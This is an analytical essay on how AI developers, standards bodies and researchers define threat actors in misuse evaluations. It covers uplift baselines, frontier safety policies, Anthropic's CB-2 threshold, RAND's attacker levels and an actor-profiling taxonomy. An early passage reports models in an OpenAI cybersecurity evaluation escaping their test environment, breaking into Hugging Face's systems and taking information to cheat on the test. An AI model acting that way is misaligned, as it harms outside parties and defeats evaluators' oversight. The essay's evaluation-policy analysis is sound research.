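# How precisely to define threat actors in AI misuse evaluations

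## What a threat actor definition does in a misuse evaluation

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI system would help someone cause a specified harm, such as spreading a dangerous pathogen or breaking into the network that runs a power station. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and government institutes and outside contractors run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Every such test rests on an assumption about the person, group or state that might cause the harm, usually called the threat actor. A threat actor definition puts that assumption in writing by describing what the actor knows, what money and time they have, and sometimes what they want.

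Misuse here means deliberate use by people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, from mistakes, and from harms that arise between many parties with no one in particular at fault. Real events can fall between these categories. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped the test environment, broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats the episode as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment. No human attacker chose Hugging Face as a target, so describing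 human attackers more carefully would do little about that kind of risk.

### One model, two actors

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a language model with a good command of laboratory biology would help someone produce a pathogen. They consider both a novice who has taken a university course or two in biology and a specialist with a doctorate and years of laboratory experience. For each, they need a threat model, which states who might cause the harm, against what target, by what steps and with what help from the AI system. Even if the pathogen and target are the same, the two threat models will differ at nearly every step, because the novice gets stuck where the specialist does not.

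A person's baseline is what they could achieve without the model, and uplift is the difference the model makes. Suppose novices get 10 per cent of the steps right with only the internet and 40 per cent with the model, while specialists go from 80 to 85 per cent. The novices' uplift is 30 percentage points and the specialists' is 5. The model has no single uplift independent of who uses it. The larger uplift is also not necessarily the larger danger, since specialists still perform far better than novices. A developer worried about how many people could do the harm will look at novices, while one worried about who is most likely to succeed might look at specialists.

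For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* (2024), researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. Within each group, they randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4. The model is long obsolete, but the design still illustrates the problem clearly, because each group has its own baseline and the same model therefore has two uplifts.

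How much elicitation an evaluation needs also depends on the threat actor. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out the most a model can do, through better prompts, extra tools or further training, and it can change results substantially. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one class of software flaw on a cybersecurity benchmark. After another team built better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when given several. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can probably elicit more than an amateur could but may not match a state, and that they cannot easily find out how good a state is at elicitation because that information is classified.

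The definition of a threat actor can affect whether a model reaches a capability threshold, the level at which a developer has said that extra safeguards apply. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a working pathogen. If the promise said "specialist" instead of "novice", whether the same model meets the threshold could change.

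### Different distances from harm

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, the American standards agency, states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". They result in part from malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints, from how companies build models into products, and from how well society defends itself. The guidance gives the example of a criminal organisation and a nation state, which might use the same ability to find software vulnerabilities in different ways, so that one capability needs two threat models. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) likewise treats the likelihood of misuse as dependent on actors' skills, resources and intentions, and notes that all of these are hard to determine.

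Musheno's primer uses the image of a gate and a ladder. A gate is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Most actors already have some rungs, and these differ between a state, a criminal organisation, a laboratory and a lone expert. AI can add rungs by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting failures, but it leaves others missing. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges, or write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the source.

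One of the primer's cases shows that how much an actor could gain from AI depends on the skills and resources they already have. In August 2026, researchers reported that they had used AI models to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and had recovered 16 viable ones from nearly 300 that they synthesised and tested. The result is striking, but it also took expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS therefore finds it hard to argue from this case that a novice will soon manage anything similar, though it allows that a well-resourced laboratory or a capable insider might benefit.

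The ladder is an illustration, not a measurement, and the charts that place actors on it come from the author's own analysis. It is also slightly too neat, because it treats the requirements of a plot as interchangeable when they are not. Good advice cannot replace fissile material, for example. Asking exactly what an actor lacks, and whether a model can supply it, is therefore more useful than asking how far the actor is from succeeding. The novice in the running example lacks both knowledge and hands-on skill, while the specialist may lack only time.

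### The actor hidden in each kind of test

Evaluators have three main ways of testing for misuse, and each of them contains an actor whether or not anybody writes one down.

Automated tasks are the cheapest to run. Evaluators put questions or exercises to the model and score its output, with no human participant. The score reflects the evaluators' own prompts and tools, so the implied user is someone who handles the model as well as they do and can act on every answer. Novices don't fit that description. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, which suggests that the novices left much of the models' ability unused. An automated score can therefore overstate what a novice could do with the model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that poor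 scores on such benchmarks are a good sign but good scores are highly ambiguous. Better tools improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance, however, so a poor score is reassuring only about actors who would get no more out of the model than the evaluators did.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. Goldstein and Sastry describe this as a way to find out whether a system can do something at least once, which differs from how useful it would be to a bad actor. The red team's own training, time and access implicitly define the threat actor being simulated. A virologist who notices an error in the model's answer and quietly works around it is simulating a specialist, even if the final report calls the actor a novice. Under U.S. AI Safety Institute guidance, evaluators should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the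 relevant threat actor, and make the task easier or grant extra access where the red team falls short.

In human uplift trials, the recruitment criteria define the threat actor. Researchers recruit people to stand in for the actor, give some of them the model, and compare them with the rest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For the biological part, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science, and could have no more than an unfinished degree in biology or a related field, or equivalent experience. The researchers excluded people below the minimum because they judged that such people could not turn instructions into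 action.

Their case for leaving out experts is more mixed. They argue that experts could already plan an attack unaided, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This does not obviously follow, because random assignment puts experts in both groups, and a high baseline would more naturally shrink the difference. Their other reason is better. Most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model newly enables people who posed no credible threat before, a group that does not include experts. Excluding experts is sound for that purpose, but it means the trial cannot measure what the model does for them.

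### When the baselines do not match

Suppose two laboratories test the same model, and the novices in the earlier example get 40 per cent of the steps right with it. Laboratory A compares them with people who may use only the tools of 2021, and who get 10 per cent right. Laboratory B lets its comparison group use everything on today's internet, including rival chatbots, and that group gets 30 per cent right. Laboratory A reports a fourfold improvement and Laboratory B reports an improvement of a third. Neither has made an error, but anyone who sees only these two results will think that Laboratory A's model is far more dangerous.

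The numbers are made up, but real evaluations do use different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, measured help to novices against the "tools available in 2021". Anthropic has compared its models with what it considers the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute guidance counts existing AI models among the alternatives. A baseline fixed at a date measures how much AI as a whole has helped novices since then, so a model may cross the threshold while adding nothing to what the public already has. A baseline that moves as new tools come out isolates what one release adds, but ten releases in a row can each add too little to matter and still help novices a great deal in total.

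The documents often leave unclear which is meant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline is someone who already has AI help. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. Researchers at RAND apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next.

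The definition of "novice" also varies between studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, gives a model example of a threat description in which a novice has at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A recent biology graduate would count as a novice under that description but would be too expert for Gupta and colleagues' trial. So there is no sensible way to rank published ratios such as 4.16 for novices answering biology questions in one study and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 in an Anthropic trial of weapons acquisition and planning.

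### What the definition is for

Part of the difficulty is that people use one definition for several purposes. Setting a capability threshold takes the least detail. The developer has to say in advance which harms it does not want to make possible for which people, and a class of actor with a stated baseline is mostly enough. Fine detail can even be a problem, since the wording has to last through several generations of models. The definition still needs a clear boundary, so that readers can tell, for example, who is not a novice.

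Designing a test takes much more detail than "basic technical background" provides. Somebody has to write the advertisement for participants, set a budget and decide how many hours participants get. McCaslin and colleagues' example threat model supplies some of this detail: a limit on education, a budget of about $15,000 and a specific obstacle, specialised laboratory technique, that the test should probe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) presents actor profiles as a way to link evaluation design to the actors that developers are worried about, and reports finding no earlier effort to standardise them across CBRN and cyber misuse together.

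Shah and colleagues distinguish capability evaluations, which assess whether safeguards are necessary, from red-teaming, which assesses whether they are sufficient. For red-teaming, an actor's knowledge of biology matters less than their persistence, their skill at getting past refusals, and whether they reach the model through a company's interface or hold a copy of it themselves. An actor can have some of these traits without the others. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. This figure is self-reported, but it is a reason not to assume that someone new to laboratory work will also struggle to get such information from a model.

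The jobs also differ in whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the threat actor. Shah and colleagues give their red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might try harder than the red team does. Overestimating the adversary is the cautious error there, but in an uplift trial it may lead evaluators to underestimate the risk. If the participants are too skilled, the baseline rises and the model has less room to help. A specialist who scores 80 per cent without the model can gain at most 20 points, so the trial may show a small uplift for a model that would have greatly increased what a novice could do.

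## Reading the definitions now in use

Most published definitions of threat actors appear in frontier safety policies, in which AI developers explain how they will test their most capable models and respond to the results. The definitions are short, and many are a single phrase inside a capability threshold. One way to judge such a phrase is to imagine using it to recruit participants for an evaluation. It may state their education, team size, money and time, replace these with a label such as "well-resourced", or leave them out.

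James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* draws on the wording of twelve developers' policies. One of the most detailed definitions he found comes from Magic, which builds AI models for writing software. Magic's threshold for cyberattacks describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who, after spending three months and $1 million of compute, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

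An evaluator could start recruiting from that description, which gives the subject of study, the time and the computing budget. The evaluator would still need a criterion for "talented", such as a grade or a competition result, and would have to decide whether the students may have any hacking experience.

The detail also lets readers object to Magic's definition. Few undergraduates have a million dollars to spend on computing, so Magic's actor is either a very unusual student or one with a wealthy backer. A faithful test would also be expensive, since the computing alone would cost $20 million if 20 participants each spent the full amount. Magic would probably have to run a smaller test and extrapolate from the result. Nobody could raise either objection against "a sophisticated actor" because the phrase is too vague, which is a point in favour of Magic's wording even if the objections are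 right.

Magic is much less exact about biology. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The passage there on Magic and biology refers only to a "non-expert malicious actor" who makes a known kind of pandemic agent and an expert who makes a new one. A company can be precise in one domain and vague in another, so it makes little sense to grade a whole policy as precise or vague.

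### What twelve developers wrote

Zhang extracted every description of an actor who might misuse a model for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks from the policies in force on 21 April 2026. In his table, eight of the twelve developers have an entry for CBRN weapons and seven have one for cyberattacks. Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI describe no actor in either domain, and Anthropic describes none for cyberattacks.

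Even these counts are slightly too high, because they include entries that don't describe an actor. One of the entries for the Emirati company G42 is a list of techniques for getting more out of a model. Meta's cyber entry sets a level of difficulty (something that expert human teams would need a month or more to find) but doesn't specify who is using the model. The following table shows the main definitions and the result of applying the recruiting exercise to each.

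| Developer and domain | Actor | What an evaluator could use | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, cyber | Talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute | Subject, level, time, computing budget | Meaning of "talented", hacking experience |
| Amazon, cyber | "Moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations | Subject and level | Team size, money, time |
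| Amazon, CBRN | "A non-subject matter expert" | Experts don't qualify | Nearly everything else |
| G42, biology | Individual with only introductory biology experience | One person, rough upper limit on knowledge | Money, time |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Rough lower limit on knowledge | Upper limit, team size, money, time |
| Microsoft, CBRN | Low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors | Education for the upper two grades | The lowest grade, money, time |
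| Meta, chemical and biological | Grades from small cells with low skill to well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Actors often work in groups | Boundaries between grades, amounts of money |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Nothing directly | Skill, amounts of money, time |

OpenAI defines "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". This sets a minimum background but no maximum, so a professor of virology would also meet it. Only the word "novice" excludes the professor, and it leaves unclear whether a recent biology graduate counts. OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model can also reach Critical without a skilled user if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention, so describing the user's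 skill would add almost nothing to that criterion.

Google DeepMind grades its CBRN actor by resources and doesn't mention skill. A retired virologist and a teenager with $5,000 each would both count as poorly resourced, although the virologist could do far more without the model. Google DeepMind also asks whether the model gives uplift in "reference scenarios" and whether this adds to expected harm on a severe scale. The scenarios may well specify the missing skill level, in which case they define the actor, rather than the published phrase.

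The "medium resourced" label still affects a security decision. Google DeepMind reasons that the actors who would gain the most CBRN help from a model are unlikely to be able to steal it at the level of RAND's OC3, the third of five grades of attacker operation. It is sensible to distinguish needing a model from being able to steal one, but the argument depends on where "medium resourced" begins and ends. A criminal group with a few million dollars might fall inside or outside that category, and it might be able to hire hackers.

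Microsoft's four risk levels for CBRN weapons, which METR reproduces, show why the boundaries between skill grades matter. A model is at the medium level if it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It is at the high level if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled actor working on a known one. It is at the critical level if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor with a known one. For known threats, the difference between high and critical therefore depends heavily on whether the person who benefits is medium-skilled or low-skilled. Microsoft gives an example of an expert (doctoral-level education in a related field) and of a medium-skilled actor (a science or engineering education), but none of a low-skilled actor, even though helping one can move a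 model to the critical level.

Meta also matches the actor's skill to the severity of the outcome. In the version of its policy that METR compared, actors with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact, while the worst outcomes involve highly skilled groups or groups with extensive resources. Meta replaced that policy in April 2026 and kept the grades of skill, but it still doesn't define where moderate skill ends and high skill begins.

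### One person, several labels

The labels become more misleading when readers compare policies, because companies label the same person differently. Microsoft would call someone with an undergraduate degree in biology and no further training medium-skilled. Anthropic would say that this person has a basic technical background, Amazon would count them as a non-expert, and OpenAI would probably class them as a novice. If Microsoft and OpenAI both reported that their models gave "novices" little help, Microsoft might have tested school leavers while OpenAI tested graduates.

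A more exact phrase can also cover people with very different skills. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Mathematics and microbiology graduates both fit, but only the microbiologists are likely to have handled bacteria. Trials of the two groups could find quite different uplifts from the same model, even though both trials would fit Anthropic's wording.

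Precise thresholds don't define the threat actor either. METR notes that xAI, like Magic, relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, so xAI can set an exact score at which it will act without describing who might use the model.

Several companies say they want realistic tests. Microsoft intends to extrapolate its elicitation to the resources actors would have, and OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects from people trying to misuse a model. Zhang objects that realism depends on the actor, so nobody can check whether a test is realistic if the actor is described only by a label. His example is the number of attempts evaluators allow. They can count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts, or at least once in a hundred. A hundred attempts is realistic for an actor who has the resources to make them and can recognize which one worked, but evaluators can't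 work out from the label "well-resourced" which number to use.

Zhang proposes to fill such gaps with a standard set of six attributes. He also notes that his survey mostly covers companies that keep their models on their own servers. Developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which let anyone download their models, mostly have not published comparable descriptions, although they cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. The twelve policies are therefore a poor guide to what the whole industry assumes about attackers.

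### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has changed one of its definitions since Zhang's survey, and the change shows how much a verdict depends on the actor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 covers weapons that already exist in some form. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an example of this actor's education but does not specify money, time or group size. The actor is the same as in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but the threshold in that policy also covered radiological and nuclear weapons and did not mention catastrophic damage.

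CB-2 covers novel weapons, and its current definition has several parts:

- The actor is a well-resourced team. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes.
- The model must be able to stand in for scarce human expertise. With it, the team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people worldwide.
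- The team must be able to get all the way from designing the agent to deploying it.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon must have the potential for consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

In its June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. These statements seem to contradict each other, since CB-2 is about well-resourced actors.

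The wording of CB-2 allows both statements to be true. A model might save a team with $5 million and six recent PhDs a year of reading and failed planning, yet the team might still be unable to complete one essential stage without a leading specialist. The model would have helped them significantly but not substituted for the specialist, so it would not have crossed CB-2. Cutting the team's budget to $2 million would not change that verdict. Replacing "substitute for" with "significantly help" could reverse it, and so could counting help with a single stage instead of the entire process. In this case the verdict depends mostly on what the model must do for the actor, and only a little on the actor's wealth or education.

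CB-2 depends heavily on what the team lacks. It describes people who have money and good scientists but no world-leading specialist. A state programme that already employs such specialists doesn't fit, because it has no need to recruit one. A model might speed up that programme considerably without meeting the definition.

Anthropic's equivalent threshold used to focus on states. The 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, referred to "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams, and a model reached the threshold if it substantially increased what they could do. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 gave such help. By April, Anthropic had changed the example to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", dropping the mention of states. On 26 May, two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card, it added the requirement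 to replace a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that follows changes in companies' terms, notes that Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a substantive change. That is hard to accept fully, because a model can help a team long before it can replace the rarest expert the team would need. Under the April wording, a model found to give significant uplift to well-resourced actors would have come much closer to meeting the threshold, although it would still have had to help with novel weapons of sufficient severity.

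There is still a reasonable case for the new wording. Any useful research tool will help a team of good scientists somewhat, so a threshold based on help has no obvious cutoff. If Anthropic is right that dependence on a few hundred specialists is the main obstacle to novel weapons, then the event to watch for is AI becoming able to replace them. The sequence of dates is a reason for outsiders to examine that premise more closely, but it doesn't show it is false.

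The new definition is also more specific, but it is hard to test. Evaluators can recruit people with recent doctorates, but they can hardly recruit a meaningful sample from a few hundred world-leading specialists, and they cannot ask anyone to build and deploy a weapon. Anthropic therefore has to infer from partial tests and expert opinion whether a model could take a specialist's place.

A verdict that a model crosses CB-2 has smaller consequences than the language might suggest. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and the actor changes again. For CB-1, developers should show that individual users and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause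 catastrophe. For CB-2, safeguards should hold up against well-funded, well-staffed attackers, and security should reflect the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of regulation. An evaluator who reads only the threshold would therefore test the safeguards against the wrong attacker.

The Mythos 5 verdict dates from June 2026 and doesn't cover later models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause for that reason doesn't imply that a model has crossed CB-2.

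### What official texts ask for

The most detailed official advice on describing actors is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-1. Its second public draft dates from January 2025. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

It asks developers to write threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile should identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities bear on each task, and the harm itself. Developers should also record how they chose the profiles, why they think the set covers enough, and how they will update it. None of the short phrases in the twelve policies contains this much detail, although a developer may keep a fuller profile in private.

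For chemical and biological weapons, the guidance separates states from non-state actors and gives three examples of the latter: an organised violent group with some funding and possible access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific expertise, and a lone actor or small group with limited expertise and resources. It suggests assessing each one's scientific experience, time, access to materials, and ability to use AI models. The last is a valuable addition because the policies rarely specify it for a particular actor, and a chemist who can retrain a model on private data poses a different threat from one who types questions into a chatbot.

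The illustrations also use some vague terms. An evaluator could recruit the scientist, because the guidance specifies a PhD or equivalent experience in a relevant biological field, but would have to guess what "some funding" and "limited expertise" mean. The cyber appendix is more precise because it describes sophistication through behaviour. It distinguishes groups that build their own tools or exploit previously unknown flaws from groups that depend on ready-made tools and simpler methods of entry. Investigators can often observe these behaviours directly, unlike "medium skill".

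The legal texts focus on the model rather than the threat actor. In the passages on thresholds that METR quotes, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

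The EU demands measurable tiers, but "significant uplift to a low-skilled actor" is not measurable until someone decides who has low skill. A developer that uses such language therefore has to define the term somewhere, if only in its test plans. The California requirement may instead encourage vagueness, because a company that must comply with its own published framework has a reason to prefer wording that is hard to breach. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance. In Zhang's survey, that framework's descriptions of actors matched those in the voluntary policy, including the vague ones.

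### The case for loose wording

Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by saying they give "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Anthropic similarly argues that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good one. The blogger thezvi concludes more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a flexible policy, which the company can rewrite at any time, ultimately depends on trust.

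The argument for relying on judgment is sound for the choice of evidence, because new kinds of test appear, old benchmarks stop being informative, and a policy that named one test would soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument for leaving the actor vague. Anthropic keeps its choice of evaluations open but still describes the CB-2 threat actor as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The footnote gives this team as an example, which leaves room for judgment about similar teams but rules out both a lone student and a superpower.

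Developers can also revise a definition as they learn more. Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between April and July 2026. Because the wording of CB-2 was fairly specific, outsiders could compare the April and May versions and dispute the difference. If the policy had referred only to "sophisticated actors", Anthropic could have changed whom it meant without changing the text.

The other defence is secrecy, because an attacker might learn where the tests were weak if a developer published exactly whom it tested for. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider sharing detailed profiles and scenarios only with a limited group, but it lists broad categories of actor and the dimensions of assessment among the things that may be useful to publish. It also says that detailed profiles for chemical and biological misuse are necessary mainly when a model may increase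 what malicious actors can do, and that simpler comparisons with existing models are usually enough otherwise.

How much an attacker could learn depends on which details the developer publishes. Suppose a developer reports that the participants were biology graduates who worked alone for three months with $15,000. An attacker gains almost nothing from this, because it doesn't change what the model will answer or how its safeguards work. A better-funded group might infer that the developer had not tested for a group like itself, but that risk is small. A list of the stages where participants failed, and of the stages the model helped them get through, would help an attacker far more. The risk of helping attackers therefore justifies withholding the pathway, but not the participants' education, budget and time. Anthropic already redacts sensitive details from its published risk reports and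 aims to have outside experts review them, and a developer could handle the pathway the same way.

Neither flexibility nor secrecy is a defence for the four policies that describe no actor. Both are reasons for a developer to say less about an attacker it has in mind, and a reader of these policies cannot tell whether the developer has one in mind.

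## Describing skill, resources and time

To be more precise than "well-resourced", an evaluator has to write an actor profile, which is a set of assumptions about one threat actor's skill, knowledge, money, time and anything else relevant to the harm. Evaluators can build on the scales that security researchers have used for years to grade attackers. But researchers built those scales for other purposes, and an attacker who is easy to place on one may not fit on another.

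### RAND's five levels

Google DeepMind took its reference to OC3 from a scale that RAND (2024) published in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND wanted companies and policymakers to share an understanding of how much security is needed to stop different kinds of attackers. After consulting experts, its researchers defined five operational capacity (OC) levels, each with a rough upper limit on the people, money and time behind an attack. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reuse the levels in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* to study the theft of techniques for building AI.

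| Level | People | Budget | Time | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience of information security | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Nothing |
| OC2 | One person with broad ability in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major attack infrastructure |
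| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including intelligence work | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

RAND's OC levels classify operations rather than actors. By its definitions, the leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, and an experienced hacker who attacks systems indiscriminately counts as OC1. Misuse evaluators should also base their profiles on the operation. If a drug cartel worth a billion dollars would give a chemical plot two people and $50,000, the profile should list those resources rather than the cartel's total wealth.

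The budgets also leave out what the attacker already owns. An OC4 operation has up to $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each, which would pay for little besides their wages. It is formidable because a state has already paid for the infrastructure. RAND points out that one more attack costs such an actor much less than developing the ability to attack. A budget is therefore not very informative unless the profile also lists the actor's existing tools, premises and access.

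RAND acknowledges that it simplifies by combining funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access into one scale. The scale works well when these rise together, but they often don't. Five criminals with $200,000 and a week to spend match OC3 in people and money but are closer to OC1 in time. RAND advises readers to pick the level that fits best and adjust for the differences. That is reasonable for a company planning its own security, but two evaluators could adjust differently and both report "OC3".

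OC3 is the most mixed level. It covers ten experienced hackers and a disgruntled senior researcher, who has far less money and hacking skill but already has access to the files. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment. That grouping is useful to someone buying security but little help to someone assessing what an AI system adds, because the hackers might want help finding software flaws while the researcher might need no help at all.

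The OC scale measures hacking skill, which is the wrong skill for biology. A virologist with 20 years in the laboratory, $500,000 and no knowledge of hacking would fall below OC1 by expertise and into OC3 by budget. The OC level still deserves a separate line in a biological profile, because it bears on whether the actor could steal the model and use it without safeguards. OC4 and OC5 are rougher than the lower levels, because the experts RAND consulted agreed less about which attacks were feasible there.

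### Separating skill from resources

OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2021) keeps an attacker's skill apart from their resources. OASIS Open is a standards body, and STIX is a format in which security teams exchange information about cyber threats. It has seven levels of sophistication:

- None: an average computer user who runs tools without understanding them and cannot launch a targeted attack.
- Minimal: someone who relies on well-known scripts that other people wrote.
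- Intermediate: someone with an IT professional's skills who uses attack toolkits proficiently and plans the attack.
- Advanced: someone who can build new tools to exploit publicly known flaws.
- Expert: someone who also attacks unknown flaws and can build tools from scratch.
- Innovator: typically a well-funded team that discovers flaws and invents new kinds of attack.
- Strategic: a state that can plant weaknesses in products during design, manufacture or delivery.

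Like the cyber appendix of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance, most of these levels describe what an attacker can do, so an evaluator can test for them. For example, to test whether a candidate is "advanced", the evaluator could describe a known flaw in an isolated practice system and ask the candidate to build a tool that exploits it.

Resources have a separate vocabulary with six levels, from lowest to highest: individual, club, contest, team, organisation and government. OASIS Open sensibly separates resources from skill because a very skilled attacker may have almost no resources, while someone who can barely run a script may have those of an organised crime ring.

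However, the top levels of the skill scale also describe resources. "Innovator" describes well-funded professionals working in teams, and "strategic" describes only states. Someone who finds unknown flaws alone and with no money has some of an innovator's skill but none of the funding, so one analyst might record this person as an expert and another as an innovator. The resource levels are also kinds of organisation rather than amounts, so a "team" could have $5,000 or $5 million.

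Security teams can tolerate this because they usually apply the labels to attackers who have left evidence, such as malware an analyst can take apart. An evaluator is describing someone who has not acted yet, so they have to supply the missing amounts as assumptions.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes threat actors by six attributes, which have 29 tiers in total and do not include motive. The paper is a 2026 master's capstone that was not peer reviewed, but its scheme is the most complete so far for describing actors in both CBRN and cyber misuse. A profile takes one tier from each attribute, or a range where the evaluator is unsure, so there are thousands of possible combinations.

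Four of the attributes describe skill, organisation and equipment. The other two are financial capacity (F1 to F5) and time horizon (T1 to T5).

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Middle tiers | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | S1: types prompts into existing products | S2: runs and controls a model independently. S3: builds tools and workflows around models. S4: alters a model's weights | S5: does what the field had thought impossible |
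| Prior domain knowledge | P1: no relevant knowledge | P2: knows the concepts and can follow protocols. P3: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach. P4: carries out and troubleshoots work independently | P5: has intuitive mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity | C1: one person, or up to four who share all the work | C2: 4 to 12 people with an informal leader. C3: 12 to 30 with defined roles. C4: 30 to 100 under central command | C5: 100 or more, with formal ways of preserving knowledge |
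| Operational infrastructure | I1: what anyone can obtain | I2: restricted facilities that somebody else controls. I3: purpose-built facilities that the actor controls | I4: large facilities that the actor can sustain |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI. Zhang adapted the tiers from STIX, but an excellent hacker who uses AI only by typing questions into a chatbot is at S1, and their hacking skill belongs under domain knowledge.

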